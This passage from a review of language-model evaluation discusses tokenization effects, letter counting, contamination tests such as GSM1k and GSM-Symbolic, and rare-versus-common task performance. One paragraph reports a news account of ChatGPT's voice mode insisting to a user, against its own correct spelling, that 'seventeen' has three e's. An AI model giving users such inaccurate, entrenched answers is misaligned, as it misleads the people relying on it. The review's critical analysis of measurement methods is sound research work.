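The researchers also gave four models the solution steps for two altered puzzles, and the average score rose from 0.66 to 0.76. Finding the rules was therefore part of the difficulty, but the models still got about a quarter of the answers wrong even with the steps. Some of those errors may have come from handling the strange words. The two puzzles were chosen for their short solutions, so they are weak evidence about the other puzzles.

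### Scoring each question by its worst version

Khouja and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, which uses the model's worst result across the versions of each question. GPT-5 scored 0.29 on this measure, compared with its average of 0.48, and the researchers conclude that its reasoning is brittle.

A model can lose a lot of points this way even if spelling has no effect on it. Suppose that a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly in each of seven versions, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that it gets all seven right is

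0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21.

Its average score is 80% and its worst-version score is 21%, although every spelling is equally easy for it. With 20 versions, its worst-version score would be about 1%. Worst-version scores are therefore comparable only if the number of versions is the same, but some of the 82 puzzles had fewer than six respellings.

Most of the benchmark's questions have several parts, so chance lowers the worst-version score less. If a model has an independent 80% chance of answering each part of a five-part question correctly, its expected score on the worst of seven versions is about 55%. Real mistakes are also not independent, because a model that misunderstands a rule may fail every version, and chance would then lower the score less.

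A better baseline would be the worst score from seven attempts at a single version. If the worst score across seven different spellings were clearly lower, the spelling would explain the difference. Without that baseline, the 0.29 is a reasonable measure of how reliably GPT-5 answers, but not of how much its answers depend on spelling. There is no human figure to compare it with, because each person in the trial saw only one version of one puzzle.

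### Newer models on new puzzles

The newest models in LingOly-TOO date from 2025, and later models are much better at olympiad puzzles. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which had never been published. Olympiad jury members graded some of the solutions by the rules they use for students, without knowing which model had written them.

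Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70 required for a gold medal, and would have come fourth among the 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. A combination of four mid-sized open models scored 20.3, even though the researchers picked the best of the four answers to each task.

The jury's grades also support Khouja and colleagues' decision not to give partial credit. An automatic score that gave partial credit rated the three weakest systems 12 to 14 points higher than the jury did. It rated the two strongest about 4 points lower, partly because it ignored their explanations. Those explanations also had faults. For some questions, Gemini gave an incorrect account of how colour words work in the language Yélî Dnye, although it gave the correct one when asked for it directly.

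These puzzles kept their original spelling, so the results don't show whether respelling still lowers the scores of the newest models. Sánchez and colleagues did remove the languages' names and background information. Five of seven models scored lower without them, but the changes were too uncertain to interpret for any single model. Opus 4.8's automatic score fell by 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 15-point fall to a 10-point rise.

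The researchers also asked nine models to pick out real words of these languages from four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly 75% of the time and Opus 4.8 52.5%. The models therefore recognised some words even in very obscure languages. But Opus scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the puzzles, 75.1 against 52.2 by automatic scoring, so its lead can't come from knowing more words.

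## The same text split into different tokens

Respelling a word changes its tokens as well as its letters, so a lower score on a respelled puzzle could come from either change. An experimenter who controls the tokenizer can separate the two effects by keeping the letters the same and changing only where the text is split. Other experiments add spaces that don't change what a program does, or train otherwise identical models with different tokenizers.

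### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use *byte-pair encoding*, which starts with single letters and builds a list of tokens by repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. If a tokenizer learns from a text containing "cat" five times, "hat" three times and "can" twice, its first new token is "at", because "a" and "t" are neighbours eight times, more than any other pair.

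| Step | Most common pair | The words afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | c·a·t, h·a·t, c·a·n |
| 1 | a + t (8 times) | c·at, h·at, c·a·n |
| 2 | c + at (5 times) | cat, h·at, c·a·n |
| 3 | h + at (3 times) | cat, hat, c·a·n |

To split new text, the tokenizer breaks it into letters and applies the same merges in the same order. The word "chat" becomes c·h·at after the first merge and c·hat after the third. Real tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and may learn more than 100,000 tokens. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between four and nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

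This tokenizer always turns "cat" into one token, which is the word's *canonical* split. But c·at and c·a·t spell the same word with tokens from the same list. (The split ca·t is impossible because "ca" is not in the list.) *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of valid splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. T(x) is the set of all token sequences that spell the text x. A model that responded only to the text would give the same output for every sequence in T(x), but training does little to encourage this because it normally uses only the canonical sequence.

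A model receives each token as an ID number, and the number for "cat" doesn't show that the word contains a t. The model has to learn spelling indirectly, for example from related words that split differently. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". The two words share no tokens, so knowing their spelling helps the model connect them.

Tokenizers can also split numbers awkwardly. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100·000·0 and 50000 becomes 500·00. The first token is a number of ten-thousands in the first case and a number of hundreds in the second. Grouping from the right gives 1·000·000 and 50·000, so the tokens line up by place value, as they would on paper.

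### Changing only the split

Zheng and colleagues ran three models on 20 standard tests, splitting the prompts either randomly into smaller pieces than usual or into single characters. The table shows the average share of its usual score that each model kept.

| | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

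Finer splits generally lowered scores more, and the models that scored higher on text with canonical tokenization also kept more of their score. Qwen's results are impressive for input unlike anything in its training.

On multiple-choice tests, the share of its score that a model keeps can understate the damage, because guessing earns points. Random splits cut OLMo's accuracy on a set of difficult school science questions from 77.0% to 39.6%, so it kept 51% of its score. Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and OLMo kept only 28% of its lead over guessing.

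An unusual split can also make it hard for a model to tell a correctly spelled word from a misspelled one. When Zheng and colleagues asked the Llama model to repeat an oddly split word, correcting any typos, it succeeded 92.0% of the time, so it could evidently read such words. But when they showed it two words, one misspelled and one correctly spelled but oddly split, and asked which was misspelled, it chose correctly only 55.8% of the time, little better than guessing.

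Base models, which have no training in following instructions, could read such words about as well. But when they continued a text split into characters, they produced garbled words such as "haviin", perhaps imitating the apparent mistakes. Instruction training largely fixed this, but it depended on the markers that separate a question from its answer. When Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model without them, the share of common English words in its output fell from 79% to 7%. Someone who tested only base models could have mistaken the garbled output for an inability to read the prompt.

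Most of this evidence comes from English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages. Relative to the original scores, random splits lowered scores by an average of 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Splitting the text into single characters lowered them by 41%, 16% and 21%. Scores tended to fall more in languages whose words already took many tokens. Further training on English text with varied splits made the models less sensitive in other languages as well, so at least part of the problem was too little training on varied splits.

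Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, studied how this tolerance develops by using copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its training. They measured how far an alternative split moved the model's internal representation of a prompt. The distance shrank during training, except in the last layer, but it never disappeared. The model was learning how tokens fit together, although nobody had trained it on alternative splits.

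They also tested the finished model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, using repeated attempts at the usual prompt, different splits of the prompt, or different typos in it. The model solved the most tasks with the usual prompt, fewer with typos and the fewest with alternative splits. It is surprising that typos did better than alternative splits, because typos change the text and often its tokens too. Jain and colleagues suggest that typos lead the model to explore more varied solutions. But typos also did better on the average success rate of a single attempt, which variety does not improve, so the alternative splits may have harmed performance more. The two changes were not matched in size, and alternative splits lengthened the prompts more.

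The model solved a few tasks only with an alternative split. Some of these successes may be luck, but a model that fails a task with the canonical split may still be able to do it.

### Spaces and names in programs

Programmers can often add a space without changing what a program does, but the space may change the program's tokens. For example, ".factorial" can reach a model as ".factor" and "ial", while ". factorial" becomes a dot and the whole word. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) report a case in which adding this space corrected a model's translation of a program.

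Li and colleagues tried 18 changes to spacing and six to naming style, such as writing "sorted_lst" for "sortedLst". They tested nine open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families on repairing, summarising and translating programs in Python and Java. Averaged over the models, the effects of these changes on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.3.

Gains and losses on different programs can cancel out, so they also calculated

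sensitivity = programs whose result flips ÷ programs that the change affects,

where a flip can go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The averages were 9.3% for names and 8.3% for spacing. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate of the nine, had a sensitivity of 6.1%. The largest single loss was in the 8-billion-weight Llama model, whose accuracy on Java programs fell from 43.2% to 34.9% when every operator had a space after it.

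The altered programs also look unusual, so tokens may not be the cause. In Java code on GitHub, empty brackets are about a thousand times rarer with a space inside than without one. A model could do worse because it was trained on little code in that style, regardless of how the tokenizer splits it.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that the way text is split into tokens matters. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, changes to naming style flipped 10.6% of results when at least one name was split differently and 6.6% when none was. But the two groups contained different programs, which may also have differed in length or difficulty. A better test would keep the original text and split it where the added space would have split it. It would also help to measure how many results flip after a trivial change elsewhere, such as rewording a comment, because a borderline answer might flip after almost any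 change to the prompt.

A model can also write the same word in different tokens. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 families to replace marked words in news articles. Across more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes wrote the original word again in different tokens, such as "unbelievable" as un·bel·ievable. Ayoobi and colleagues call these "phantom edits" and infer that the model treats the new tokens as a new word.

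A simpler explanation is that the model failed to find a replacement and copied the word. The brackets the researchers put around the words may also have contributed, since many tokenizers use different tokens for the same word after a bracket and after a space. When the researchers blocked the alternative tokens, models often made a real replacement. But blocking ways to write the old word makes a new one more likely, whatever caused the original failure.

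### Models that differ only in their tokenizers

Comparing Llama with Qwen can't isolate the effect of their tokenizers, because the models also differ in their training data and design. To avoid this problem, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models for *TokSuite*, each with about a billion weights and a different existing tokenizer. The models shared the same design, data mix and, as far as possible, starting weights.

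The models answered easy questions, such as naming the capital of France, and then the same questions with typos, missing accents, unusual characters and other changes. The questions were in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. If a model's accuracy falls from A to A′, its relative loss is (A − A′)/A. The table gives this loss for six of the tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | English typos and similar noise | The same in other languages | Styled characters | Average of all changes |
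|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 10% | 18% | 51% | 17% |
| XGLM | 12% | 22% | 11% | 22% |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 14% | 18% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 19% | 55% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2 | 15% | 24% | 59% | 26% |
| Tekken | 14% | 21% | 54% | 27% |
| Average of all 14 | 15% | 21% | 53% | 24% |

The clearest effect is in the column for styled characters, such as letters inside circles. XGLM's tokenizer converts these to ordinary letters before they reach the model, and XGLM lost 11% while most other models lost more than half. However, the conversion also leaves the model unable to distinguish styled letters from ordinary ones.

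ByT5 splits all text into single bytes, so a typo never breaks a familiar token into strange pieces. Its model lost 4% on English spelling and grammar mistakes, against an average of 11%. But on English typos and similar noise it was hardly better than the others, and over all the changes it lost 22%, close to the average of 24%. Most of the harm must therefore come from something other than broken tokens, perhaps from the altered text itself being unfamiliar.

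TokenMonster had the smallest average drop in score, despite learning its 32,000 tokens from English alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that it splits the same word more consistently, for example by treating "hello" the same with and without a space before it. However, its model also scored lower on the unaltered questions, so its score had less room to fall before reaching the guessing rate.

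The tokenizers differ in several ways at once. The researchers also trained only one model with each, so some small differences could be due to chance in training. The models were trained on equal numbers of tokens but different amounts of text, about 100 gigabytes for ByT5's model and about 471 for Gemma-2's. A follow-up with four models trained on equal amounts of text indicated that data quantity did not explain the differences in robustness. Making the Llama-3.2 version larger helped only a little, with losses of 26% at both 300 million and 1 billion weights and 22% at 7 billion.

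### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the popular explanation that a model receives text as chunks rather than as the letters a person sees.

Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, tested this explanation on words of 4 to 10 characters, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B. They calculated how features of each word correlated with accuracy, without changing how the word was split into tokens. In the GPT-4o results below, a correlation of zero means no linear relation, and a negative correlation means accuracy tends to fall as the feature increases.

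| Task | Accuracy | Word length | Number of tokens | Size of the correct answer | Length of the token holding the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | 89.5% | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.34 | – |
| Count the different letters | 65.5% | −0.30 | −0.11 | −0.10 | – |
| Find a letter's first position | 64.7% | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| Find a letter's last position | 63.1% | −0.18 | 0.02 | −0.13 | −0.26 |

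GPT-4o's accuracy at counting a letter was almost unrelated to the number of tokens in the word and much more strongly related to how many times the letter occurred. The model had more trouble giving a letter's position when the letter was inside a long token, as one would expect if tokens hide the order of their letters. All these correlations are modest, though, and long tokens tend to occur in long words, which were also harder.

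These results do not rule out the popular explanation that models miscount letters because tokens hide them. One-token and three-token words both hide most of their letters, so the number of tokens might make no difference even if hidden letters caused every error. A direct test has to give each letter its own token. Zheng and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using words that its tokenizer normally keeps whole. The model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, which removed about a fifth of the errors. Hidden letters probably cause some miscounts, but the model still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong when each letter had its own token.

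Other evidence points to trouble with counting itself. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) finds that openly released models fail to count repeated tokens because of a "routing failure" inside the network. Tokenization is an unlikely cause because the items being counted are whole tokens, which the model receives directly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to most questions, and this bias is weak evidence about whether they knew the spelling.

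Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a similar failure in a viral video from September 2026. ChatGPT's voice mode repeatedly said that "seventeen" has three e's. It had spelled the word aloud correctly, with all four, so it had the letters available. Landymore reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, and not GPT-6.

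Leading models now answer the strawberry question correctly, but the question is too famous to be a good test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still got slight variations wrong. An extra r in the word and a distracting remark in brackets were enough to make Gemini fail. The paper also presents screenshots as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. Its examples were selected from a few attempts to trip the models up, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. A model can avoid the problem by spelling the word out before counting or by running a line of code.

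### Maps, boards and other grids

Grids drawn in text characters pose a similar problem. The two rows below are from a map in which # is a wall and a dot is floor. A tokenizer that has learned "##" and ".." as tokens split them.

| Row | Tokens | Columns that each token covers |
|---|---|---|
| #..# | # · .. · # | 1, 2–3, 4 |
| ##.# | ## · . · # | 1–2, 3, 4 |

The second cell of the first row is the first half of a token, and the cell below it is the second half of a different token. A person can find the lower cell by looking down, but a model has to work out how many columns each token covers.

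*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) contains ten tasks that require this kind of precision but little other reasoning, such as reading maps, finding five stones in a row on a Gomoku board, and drawing tables with straight columns. Among the large models, reasoning models consistently did better than the others. DeepSeek-R1, for example, wrote out a Gomoku board character by character before answering.

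The improvement was largest in a task that gave models a record of keystrokes, including backspaces, and asked for the final text. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0%, GPT-5 scored 100% and DeepSeek-R1 94%. On this and a related typing task, GPT-4 wrote an average of 22 tokens per answer and GPT-5 wrote 1,011. Hou and colleagues attribute the weaker models' failures to tokens that obscure individual letters. But a record of keystrokes presumably lists the letters one by one, so GPT-4's zero may mostly reflect how little reasoning it wrote out. On a task that involved encoding and decoding messages, o4-mini's score rose from 14% at low reasoning effort to 38% at high effort.

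ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another, raises the same issue. A tester can write the grid as rows of digits, put spaces between the digits, list the coordinates of the coloured cells, or show the model a picture. The solution stays the same, but changing the format changes more than the tokens. A list of coordinates gives the model positions it would otherwise have to work out, and a picture tests its vision. If a model reliably solves a puzzle in one format and fails in another, it can evidently find the rule, so the second format must be causing the failure.

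### When splitting letters apart is a fair control

Splitting a word into letters makes its spelling visible, but lengthens the prompt and can make the word look misspelled. If the score does not rise, these drawbacks may have cancelled out the benefit. The letter-by-letter control in LingOly-TOO had the same problem. Even on CUTE, a set of exercises in spelling and rearranging letters, single-character tokens lowered the scores of all three models that Zheng and colleagues tested. Llama's score fell from 68.0% to 52.7%, although the same kind of split had helped it count letters.

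A gain is more informative, but it can also have more than one cause. Single-character tokens raised Llama's accuracy from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a program, a task that does not obviously depend on individual letters. A model does a round of computation for each token, so a finer split gives it more computation as well as making the letters more visible. Splitting an irrelevant part of the prompt just as finely would show how much the extra computation helps.

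The best control of this kind changes the grouping without adding tokens, just as Thimmaiah and colleagues used single-token symbols to avoid making their programs longer. Zheng and colleagues did this with ten-digit sums. Llama's tokenizer normally splits 8492079913 into 849·207·991·3, and they changed this to 8·492·079·913. Both versions have four tokens, all ordinary groups of digits, so extra computation or strange tokens can't easily explain why accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Much of the model's apparent weakness at arithmetic came from how its tokenizer grouped the digits.

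People who use a model through a company's website usually can't choose how it splits text into tokens, so they separate a word's letters with hyphens or spaces. Uzan and Pinter object that this adds noise, lengthens the input and makes it unlike the model's training text. A tester can check whether the model can still read the hyphenated word by also asking what it means. If a model can define "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" but still miscounts the r's, the error is unlikely to come from trouble reading the word or from tokens hiding its letters.

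## Measuring the effect of earlier exposure with new questions

Any published question can become too well known to be a good test, as the strawberry question did. The obvious remedy is to write new questions and see whether scores fall. How to interpret a drop in scores depends on what the model had seen before. For example, in one school problem, James writes three pages to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624.

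| Earlier exposure to | What the training text contained | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | James's letters and the answer | The model recalls 624 |
| A close relative | The same story with five pages and four friends | The model recalls the steps and puts in the new numbers |
| The kind of task | Thousands of other school word problems | The model has had practice |

Changing the name and the numbers detects a model that has memorized only the answer, 624, but not one that has memorized the steps. A new question about something else detects both, unless it resembles another published question. Neither design measures the third kind of exposure, to the kind of task, because the new question is still a school word problem. To measure that, a tester has to compare common kinds of task with rare ones.

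### New questions written to match old ones

James's letters come from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 it was a standard test, and many people suspected that models had trained on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a matching set, GSM1k, without any help from language models. The writers produced 2,108 problems, of which 1,205 made it into the final set. The researchers kept the set private. (The unpublished linguistics puzzles in LingOly-TOO and Corrêa and colleagues' newly generated planning tasks follow the same idea.)

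| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The largest drop was 8 points, and the leading models of the time showed almost none. Even the models whose scores dropped could solve many problems they had never seen. Microsoft's small Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still got half of the new questions right.

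To find out whether memory caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned the questions a higher probability tended to drop more, but the relation was modest (a rank correlation of 0.36, p = 0.03). Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops although it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models hardly dropped at all, although their training data contained a few GSM8K questions.

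Zhang and colleagues infer that contamination is only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained models on data that resembled GSM8K, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Unlike training on similar data, choosing a version this way involves no exposure, but it would also produce a score that the model could not match on new questions.

The measured drop also depended on the prompt. With the standard prompt, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL scored only 18.7% on GSM8K and 3 points higher on the new questions. With different wording and worked examples in the prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 69.6% on the new questions, one of the larger drops in the study, which testing with the standard prompt alone would have missed.

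### Why matched difficulty is hard to establish

A drop in score is evidence of exposure only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues controlled for difficulty more carefully than most. They matched the two sets by estimated number of steps and size of the answers, and ran three further checks.

People were shown four old questions and one new one and asked to pick the odd one out. They chose correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This shows that the old and new questions look alike, but not that they are equally hard.

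They also had 14 people solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. On average, people solved 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. But individual results varied by about one problem either way, so a test with so few people could easily have missed a 10% difference.

The third check used models released before GSM8K existed. In principle this is the best of the three checks, because those models cannot have seen the old questions, but they were too weak to give a useful comparison. The largest GPT-2 model scored 0.9% on the old set and 0.7% on the new one. With this floor effect, the two sets could differ greatly in difficulty and still produce similar scores.

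The researchers' filtering may also have affected difficulty. They threw out every problem on which a second person disagreed with the writer's answer, about a third of the total. That removed mistakes, but probably also some of the harder problems. If GSM1k did end up slightly easier, a model with equal scores on both sets may still have gained a point or two from exposure to the older set.

### Old questions with new names and numbers

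Reusing the old questions avoids some of these problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) created *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models, and the table shows eight of them.

| Model | 100 original questions | New versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | −11.6 |
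| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | −11.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-trained | 87.0% | 79.1% | −7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | −5.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | +0.6 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | +1.5 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that every model's score fell, but their own figures contradict this. They suggest contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesize, much more broadly, that language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

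Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6 points on GSM1k but none here. Memorizing the steps of the old questions, but not their answers, would produce this pattern. However, the model's drop on GSM1k shrank to about 2 points with the second prompt, so the contrast may not mean much.

### The dispute over the statistics

The hypothesis about reasoning rested partly on how much scores varied from one set of 100 versions to the next. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov point out that chance alone produces such variation. If a model has a probability p of answering each of N questions correctly, the standard deviation of its number of correct answers is

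√(Np(1 − p)).

With N = 100 and Gemma's average of 79.1%, this comes to 4.1. The actual figure was 3.0, so Gemma's scores varied less than this simple model predicts.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that a solver who truly understands a question should get every version of it right, so any variation in the results is a bad sign. This ideal is coherent, but people who fully understand a problem also miscopy numbers and forget to carry.

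The average drop is more important, but it is hard to assess because the original score comes from only 100 questions. For Gemma's 87 correct answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 92%, which just includes its average on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions behind this interval, but they reject those assumptions. The calculation is too cautious because it treats the two sets of questions as unrelated. The new versions come from the same 100 questions, so if those happened to be easy, the new versions should be easy too.

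Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a method that takes this into account. They reran 20 of the open models and fitted

log[P/(1 − P)] = a + bV + cγ,

where P is the chance of a correct answer and a is different for each template, so that some can be easier than others. V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original question. The last term, γ, measures how large the numbers in the question are, by adding up their logarithms. A value of b clearly below zero means that a model did worse on the new versions for some reason other than larger numbers.

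Without the γ term, only eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. This is still far more than the roughly one false positive expected by chance from 20 tests at the usual threshold. The other twelve may also have dropped by amounts too small to detect with 100 original questions.

The γ term matters because the new versions contain larger numbers. One template comes from a question about a child with 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, 62 toys in total. The template allows totals only from 100 to 500, so it cannot generate the original question. A new version might have 90 blocks, 70 animals, 40 rings and 300 toys in total, which raises γ from 5.1 to 7.9. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone, close to its overall drop of 5.9.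 For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the estimated drop was 0.8 points.

When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Phi-2's drop also disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns. Mirzadeh and colleagues' data therefore offer some evidence of exposure in a few small models, but very little evidence about whether language models in general can reason.

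### An irrelevant remark about kiwis

The best-known result from *GSM-Symbolic* comes from a different change to the questions, which tests distraction more than exposure. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of the kiwis he picks on Sunday are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five from the total. When questions included such remarks, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

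*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats this test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its altered questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 problems. The scores again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 then judged which remarks were irrelevant and kept only 117. One of the rejected remarks stated that a price had been lower last month, which a reader might reasonably take as the price to use. On the 117 remaining questions, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

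This is a serious objection to the original test, since even GPT-4o, one of the models in the 2024 study, did well once the ambiguous remarks were removed. But using one language model to decide which remarks should not confuse another is somewhat circular. If the same things tend to mislead different models, the filter would remove the questions that expose the weakness. A second audit, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the losses were still not significant. Having people judge the remarks would settle the matter better.

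School word problems are now too easy to reveal much about leading models, however one interprets the older scores. GPT-4o and o1-mini already scored about 95% on the new versions in 2024.

### Unseen problems that were also harder

Harder material leaves more room for a drop, but it makes matching more difficult. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked three models to design finite automata that accept some strings of letters and reject the rest. The "seen" problems came from textbooks and websites with published solutions. The researchers wrote 60 of the "unseen" problems by hand and generated another 120 from random automata.

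| Model | Seen | Unseen | Points lost | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% | 63.5 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% | 55.7 | 65% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 89.5% | 59.1% | 30.4 | 34% |

The paper's abstract gives the drops as "30-64%", but the figures are percentage points. Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on such tasks mostly reflects memorisation.

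The leading example from Shelat and colleagues suggests another explanation. The seen problem asks for an automaton that accepts strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is an a. The unseen one requires the fourth-to-last letter to be an a and also forbids "bb" anywhere before an a. All three models solved the first and failed the second. Shelat and colleagues say that the two require similar reasoning, but the second needs a much larger automaton. The first automaton has to remember the last three letters, so it needs 2³ = 8 states. The second needs 17, and a mistake in any of them makes the whole answer wrong.

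The rest of the unseen set is difficult too. Shelat and colleagues rate 41% of it as hard, which for the generated problems means at least 13 states. Many of the descriptions are long formulas with several layers of brackets. They don't rate the difficulty of the seen problems, which include standard exercises like accepting strings with an even number of a's.

Difficulty and prompting both affected how well the models did. After three rounds of hints, GPT-5.1 had solved all the easy problems it had initially failed, but only 46% of the hard problems it had initially failed. When the prompt told Gemini to try four construction methods, its score on unseen problems rose from 29.3% to 54.0%, recovering almost half of the drop.

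The unseen problems were therefore both newer and harder, and the results don't show how much each difference contributed. It is also unclear how the three scores on the seen set were calculated, because none corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of the stated 90 problems. A fairer test would pair each published problem with a new one that has an equally long description and the same number of states in its smallest solution. Changing only "third-to-last" to "second-to-last" would make the new problem easier than the original, so a failure on it would be much better evidence of memorisation.

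### Common and rare tasks

A model can also do better on some tasks just because people write about them more often. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do best when the task and the correct answer are common in its training text.

One test used the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "omf". The method is the same for any shift, but 13 is by far the most familiar because internet forums have long used it to hide spoilers and punchlines. The models did better on the common version of such tasks than on the rare one.

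The cipher comparison has a flaw, though, because shifting 13 places forwards in a 26-letter alphabet gives the same result as shifting 13 places back. A solver who shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer with a shift of 13, but not with 12. Another of their pairs avoids this problem. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 has no familiar use. The models again did better with the familiar formula.

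The effect of common answers is easier to isolate because the cipher can stay the same. With a shift of 13, "gur png fng" decodes to "the cat sat" and "fng png gur" to "sat cat the". Both messages contain the same letters and take the same steps to decode. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

GPT-4 may have decoded most of the letters correctly and used context to fix the rest, rather than only guessing. If it reached "the cbt sat", for example, it could correct "cbt" to "cat", as a person does when reading bad handwriting. This works only if the message makes sense. GPT-4's decoding was evidently unreliable, but that was hard to see when the correct answer was a probable sentence.

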